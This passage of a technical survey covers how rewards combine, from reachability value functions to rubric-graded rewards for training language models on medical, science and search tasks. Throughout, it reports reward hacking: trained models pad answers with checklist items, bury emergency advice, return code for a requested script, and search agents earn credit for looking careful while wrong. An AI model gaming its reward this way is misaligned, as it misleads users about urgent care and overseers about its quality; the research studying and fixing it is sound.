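For a finished run with two targets, the minimum of the two scores is positive exactly when the run succeeds at both. But during a run, the minimum of the two values can be positive even when the agent can't reach both targets. Suppose the agent has 8 steps left, with coffee 5 steps to its left and mail 5 steps to its right. Both values are positive because it can reach either one in time, but reaching both takes 15 steps.

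Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) give the correct rule in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. It replaces the two targets with a single new one:

$$\tilde r=\max\bigl\{\min(r_1,V_2),\ \min(r_2,V_1)\bigr\}.$$

The system is at the new target when it is at one of the original targets and can still reach the other. In the example, the agent would arrive at the coffee with 3 steps left and the mail 10 steps away, so $V_2$ is negative there and the coffee station doesn't count. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) covers a related task, in which the system must keep avoiding obstacles after it reaches its goal. Reaching the goal then counts only if the system can stay safe afterward, which would rule out arriving too fast to stop.

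Hirsch and colleagues allow for an opponent, such as unpredictable wind, that pushes the system in the worst direction. For the rule to be exact in this case, they also require that delaying the switch to the second part of the task never makes that part easier. This condition holds when the remaining job is to reach targets before a fixed deadline, but it can fail if a new obstacle starts to matter once the system has reached its first target.

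In their counterexample, the system passes its first target in an early time window and may pass it again in a later one. If the early visit is counted, the opponent can push the system into the new obstacle. If the system waits, the opponent can push it out of reach of the later window. The calculation therefore predicts failure. Yet every possible run succeeds, because a run pushed towards the obstacle also makes the later window, and a run that misses the later window also misses the obstacle. The score is assigned to a finished run, so it can be based on whichever visit worked, but the calculation has to settle whether to count the early visit when it happens. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) handles some composite tasks by adding a separate score for the state at the deadline.

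The rule still requires many value functions when the agent can choose the order. To reach $N$ targets in any order, the algorithm calculates one for every non-empty subset of them, or 1,023 for ten targets. Each subset is a possible combination of errands left to do, which is the same information a reward machine stores in its states.

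## Medical answers scored by a checklist

A reward machine needs a detector for each event. A simple program can detect that an agent has reached the coffee station, but not whether a medical answer makes clear when to call an ambulance. Developers who train language models on such tasks often use a second language model as a judge. The judge checks each answer against a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for that question. The reward is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total weight so that it lies between 0 and 1.

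In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rewards of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medicine and science questions. Stronger language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The first three labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so meeting one important and one optional criterion exactly makes up for missing an essential one.

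Gunjal and colleagues also wanted a judge to be able to assess each criterion in isolation. This makes judging easier, but it means an answer gets credit for recommending plenty of fluids even if it also tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

Gunjal and colleagues compared the sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gives after reading the whole rubric, with no formula for combining the criteria. The single rating worked best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained with the single rating scored up to 31% higher than one trained with ratings given without a rubric. The researchers found the sum's fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret.

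### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how training on a weighted-sum reward changed the medical answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each of 300 training steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their question.

The researchers scored the trained model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, like those in training. Appropriateness uses physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

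The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first required an answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second required it to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

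A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, and no clinician read the answers. On an earlier set of answers labelled by physicians, its judgments agreed with the physicians' almost as well as theirs agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), though less well on complex answers. The size of the drop varied with the judge, from 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric, and chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided, respectively.

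### What a sum pays for

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, which an answer meets independently with probabilities $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_2 = 0.9$ and $p_3 = 0.2$. The first two are easy to meet, such as reminding the parents to offer fluids and to let the baby rest. The third is correctly deciding whether the baby needs a doctor today. With equal weights, the expected reward is $(p_1+p_2+p_3)/3$, so raising any one of the probabilities by 0.1 adds about 0.033.

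If the answer instead earns 1 point for meeting all three criteria and nothing otherwise, the expected reward is the product of the probabilities. The value of improving one criterion then depends on the other two:

$$\frac{\partial(p_1p_2p_3)}{\partial p_3}=0.9\times0.9=0.81,\qquad \frac{\partial(p_1p_2p_3)}{\partial p_1}=0.9\times0.2=0.18.$$

Raising the hard criterion's probability now adds 4.5 times as much to the expected reward as raising an easy one's by the same amount. This matters because easy criteria take less training to improve. Suppose the same amount of training could raise an easy criterion's probability by 0.09 or the hard one's by 0.03. Under the sum, the easy improvement adds 0.030 to the expected reward and the hard one adds only 0.010. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the easy improvement adds 0.016 and the hard one adds 0.024.

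*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the general form of this argument as a fact about the objective, not a proof of what a training algorithm will find. The argument is also limited because an all-or-nothing rule gives the most reward for meeting whichever criterion is missing, regardless of its importance. If the model already made the right decision 90% of the time but rarely mentioned rest, the reward would be 0.81 for mentioning rest and only 0.18 for improving the decision.

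The rule also gives very little reward for improving an answer that is far from complete. If ten criteria each hold independently half the time, making one more likely to hold raises the expected reward by $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, per unit of probability, compared with 0.1 under an equal-weight sum.

### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, applies the all-or-nothing rule to groups of criteria. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each question into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency and planning tests, and rewrites each group as a short description. The description ends with a failure clause, a condition that costs the group all its credit, such as delaying urgent care. If $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

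$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

In practice the judge reads each description and gives one verdict per group.

If summed rewards favor low-effort additions to an answer, the effect should be measurable without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one kind of edit at a time and recorded the average change in reward, in points out of 100. They also tested a version of the checklist that groups the original criteria without rewriting them.

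| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing alone moves each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little. The summed reward rises substantially when an answer names an item, but barely falls when the key advice is deleted. If the two effects add up, an answer that replaces its key advice with the name of a test or a disease gains about 6 points.

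Grouping removes the credit for naming an item, but it doesn't make the key advice much more valuable. This is probably because many groups had failed before the edit, so the edit couldn't reduce their credit.

### Changing only the way ticks combine

The researchers then trained a model on each version of the reward. Every figure below is an average over three training runs, except the untrained model's.

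| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

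Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had also found to work best, recovered nearly two-fifths, as much as ProRubric did. It requires no grouping or rewriting, but it gives the designer only a single number, without marks for each criterion to show what went wrong.

Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out an effect at shorter lengths. In a separate comparison, where ProRubric and the sum had the same limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric in 83% of the medical pairs it decided.

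The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave nothing for formatting and duplicates, and subtracted points for needless tests. This reweighting didn't help, but the change was mild. Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list, so if the original weights were roughly equal, tripling the critical ones raised their share of the reward to just under 40%. A designer could still try much larger weights.

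Another team had already collected six sample answers to each question and kept the one with the highest rubric score. A model was trained to imitate those answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. A checklist can therefore pick good answers from a ready-made set, even though a model that optimises the same kind of checklist learns to exploit it. But the fine-tuned model did worse outside its training material, losing 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions.

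### Where all-or-nothing scoring falls short

Strictness itself doesn't explain the gains. When the judge gave each ProRubric group a score from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail, appropriateness was 36.3, about the same as with strict groups. The researchers therefore don't claim that a hard conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

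Merging all the criteria into one pass-or-fail group gave an appropriateness score of 36.9 but reduced coverage to 33.5. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question, and in about two-thirds of cases all eight answers got the same reward. That is roughly the rate expected if each answer had a 5% chance of passing, since the chance of all eight failing would be $0.95^8$, or about 0.66.

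Ties are less common with several groups, but a high score in one group can again make up for a low score in another. In one training question, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the 32 criteria into groups for recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20).

An answer that satisfies every group except the emergency one gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer that satisfies every group except the one on causes gets 49%, even though it tells the user to go to hospital. An answer also fails the emergency group if it leaves out the advice not to eat or drink, so it loses as many points as one that never mentions the hospital.

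This remaining addition may be why ProRubric's answers still grew to three times the length of the untrained model's. No model trained with any version of the rubric reward scored higher on appropriateness than the untrained model, whose short, cautious answers meet more of the physicians' criteria but leave out much of what the detailed rubrics require. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in 67% of the pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

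A penalty for departing from the untrained model, which designers often add to limit reward hacking, changes this trade-off. With the summed reward, the strongest penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3 but left coverage at 28.4, because the model had barely learned anything. At a quarter of that strength, the summed reward gave only 27.9 on appropriateness, while ProRubric gave 48.0 with a coverage of 30.5. ProRubric with a moderate penalty therefore kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and gained about 4 points of coverage.

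The sum also did slightly better on ResearchQA, a benchmark that tests how fully an answer covers a research question. It scored 62.9 against ProRubric's 61.1 with the smaller model and 65.8 against 64.9 with the larger one, though the two rewards tied in one of the three pairs of training runs with the smaller model. Models trained with ProRubric tend to summarise the main methods in a field, while those trained on the sum also list rare ones. Adding up the entries suits a reader who wants a complete list, since that reader may accept one extra entry in place of a missing one.

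Training on a sum doesn't always make answers less appropriate. Using the same four general questions in every field, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first, the researchers measured these changes from the untrained model:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

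The researchers can't fully explain the improvement in writing, but they suggest that the model may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. In science, an answer gets no credit for merely naming an item, because the criteria require steps such as deriving a threshold energy. But the summed score still rewards correct material that nobody asked for, and the answers lose focus. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the lost points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so in science the wording of the criteria matters as well as the rule for combining them.

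### Were the criteria at fault?

A competing explanation is that the rubrics omit important ways an answer can fail. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues gave this explanation for the same reversal earlier in 2026, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, and judges without one preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present.

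An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this view. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness without it | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the extra criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as the 8.9 from grouping. Adding the criterion and switching to ProRubric together recovered 17.1. Missing criteria and summing the scores both seem to cause harm, and fixing one doesn't remove the need to fix the other.

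The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. It also seems to work mainly by discouraging long answers. The training judge marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing the criterion. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

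The judge can also distort a sum by separating good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this with a criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, which is the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that truly meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then affects the expected reward as though its weight were $w_k\Delta_k$. A perfect judge that scores each criterion 0 or 1 would have a gain of 1 on all of them. In their data, the gain averaged 0.71 and varied widely between criteria.

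Equalising the gains made rankings worse. Even when the correction was calculated from the true labels, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers, then add the scores as before. This gave the best rankings among the methods they compared. However, they define the right order as the one that puts answers meeting more criteria first, so they assume in their tests that meeting any criterion can make up for missing any other.

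### Vetoes, essential criteria and prerequisites

Some designers leave most of the checklist as a sum but let failure on a few criteria cancel it. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) offers a test for choosing those criteria. A condition is a gate if an answer that fails it completely is out of contention, even if it does well on everything else. For the feverish baby, advice on when to seek urgent care would be a gate, while a reminder about fluids would not. Marom multiplies the gates together and then by the sum of the other terms, as the NAVSIM driving score does. Marom tested products of terms in prompts for film recommendations, not in training.

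*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds vetoes during training, as the model finds loopholes. The reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets, but it falls to 0 if the answer breaks any of these added constraints. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", so the model returned Python code. The judge then added a constraint that the script must be for a broadcast.

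With ten ordinary criteria and one such constraint, returning Python code would lower an averaged reward by only one-eleventh. To isolate the veto's effect, Li and colleagues trained one model with the new constraints averaged into the reward. They trained another with vetoes but without the reference answers that help the judge find loopholes. InfoBench measures how well a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard measures how well it handles difficult user requests.

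| Reward | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed criteria | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| New constraints, averaged in | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| New constraints, with veto | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| With veto, no reference answers | 77.4 | 4.4 |

The veto improved both scores, but if the constraint behind a veto is wrong, it can cancel the reward for a good answer. An average would limit that harm. People who checked the judge's decisions agreed with 99% of them when the judge had a reference answer and 67% when it didn't. Without reference answers, the model scored lower on InfoBench than one trained on fixed criteria with no vetoes.

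Other designers mark essential criteria before training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* for a model that answers questions about images. The model's reward is a weighted sum that falls to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the model scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than one trained only on whether its final answer was correct. The two rewards also differ in other ways, including how the judge checks each criterion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of setting the reward to 0.

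Their gate also depends on the other answers to the same question, so a good answer can get no reward because others were slightly better. Before applying the gate, they rescale each criterion's scores across the group, so that if all the answers are above the pass mark, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. Suppose the answers score between 0.92 and 0.99 on each of two essential criteria. An answer that scores 0.97 on both is rescaled to below 1 on both. That counts as partly meeting two essential criteria, so its reward is 0.

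In some checklists, one criterion has value only if another holds. The correct dose of a drug is worthless if the drug is wrong, but the right drug without a dose may still be useful. A reward that requires both would give no credit for the drug alone. If $x$ is 1 for the right drug and $y$ is 1 for the right dose, a reward of $ax+cxy$ gives $a$ for the drug and adds $c$ for the dose only when the drug is right.

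*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea with a graph that records which criteria depend on which. The graph is meant to prevent "false credit propagation", which is awarding points for a later step when an earlier one has failed. The graph can represent finer distinctions than ProRubric's groups, but someone has to label the relations between criteria for every rubric.

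### A search agent rewarded for looking careful

Outside medicine, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a model that answers factual questions by searching a collection of documents. The model's reward was the sum of five terms. The first was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the answer's words match the correct ones. The second rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three subtracted points for many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

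At step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50 and still looked healthy, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, training broke down as the model's outputs became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, and training broke down again at step 1,416.

Verma's repair makes the other four terms, with total $A$, depend on correctness. If $F$ is the F1 score and $\sigma(F)=1/(1+e^{-F})$, the new reward is

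$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,A.$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F=0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. A completely wrong answer can therefore no longer earn points for appearing well supported. Because $A$ also includes the penalties for wasteful searching, such an answer gets 0 whether it followed one search or twenty.

Training on F1 alone also failed: the model searched more and more without answering better, so the extra terms were useful. With all five terms but no gate, training continued but gave worse results. A gate with a constant weight did worst of the four variants Verma tested. Verma warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model can't learn from the extra terms.

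Part of the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% could come from differences in testing if the two measurements didn't use exactly the same setup. Two evaluations of one of Verma's later models, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the fall, and Verma doesn't resolve it.
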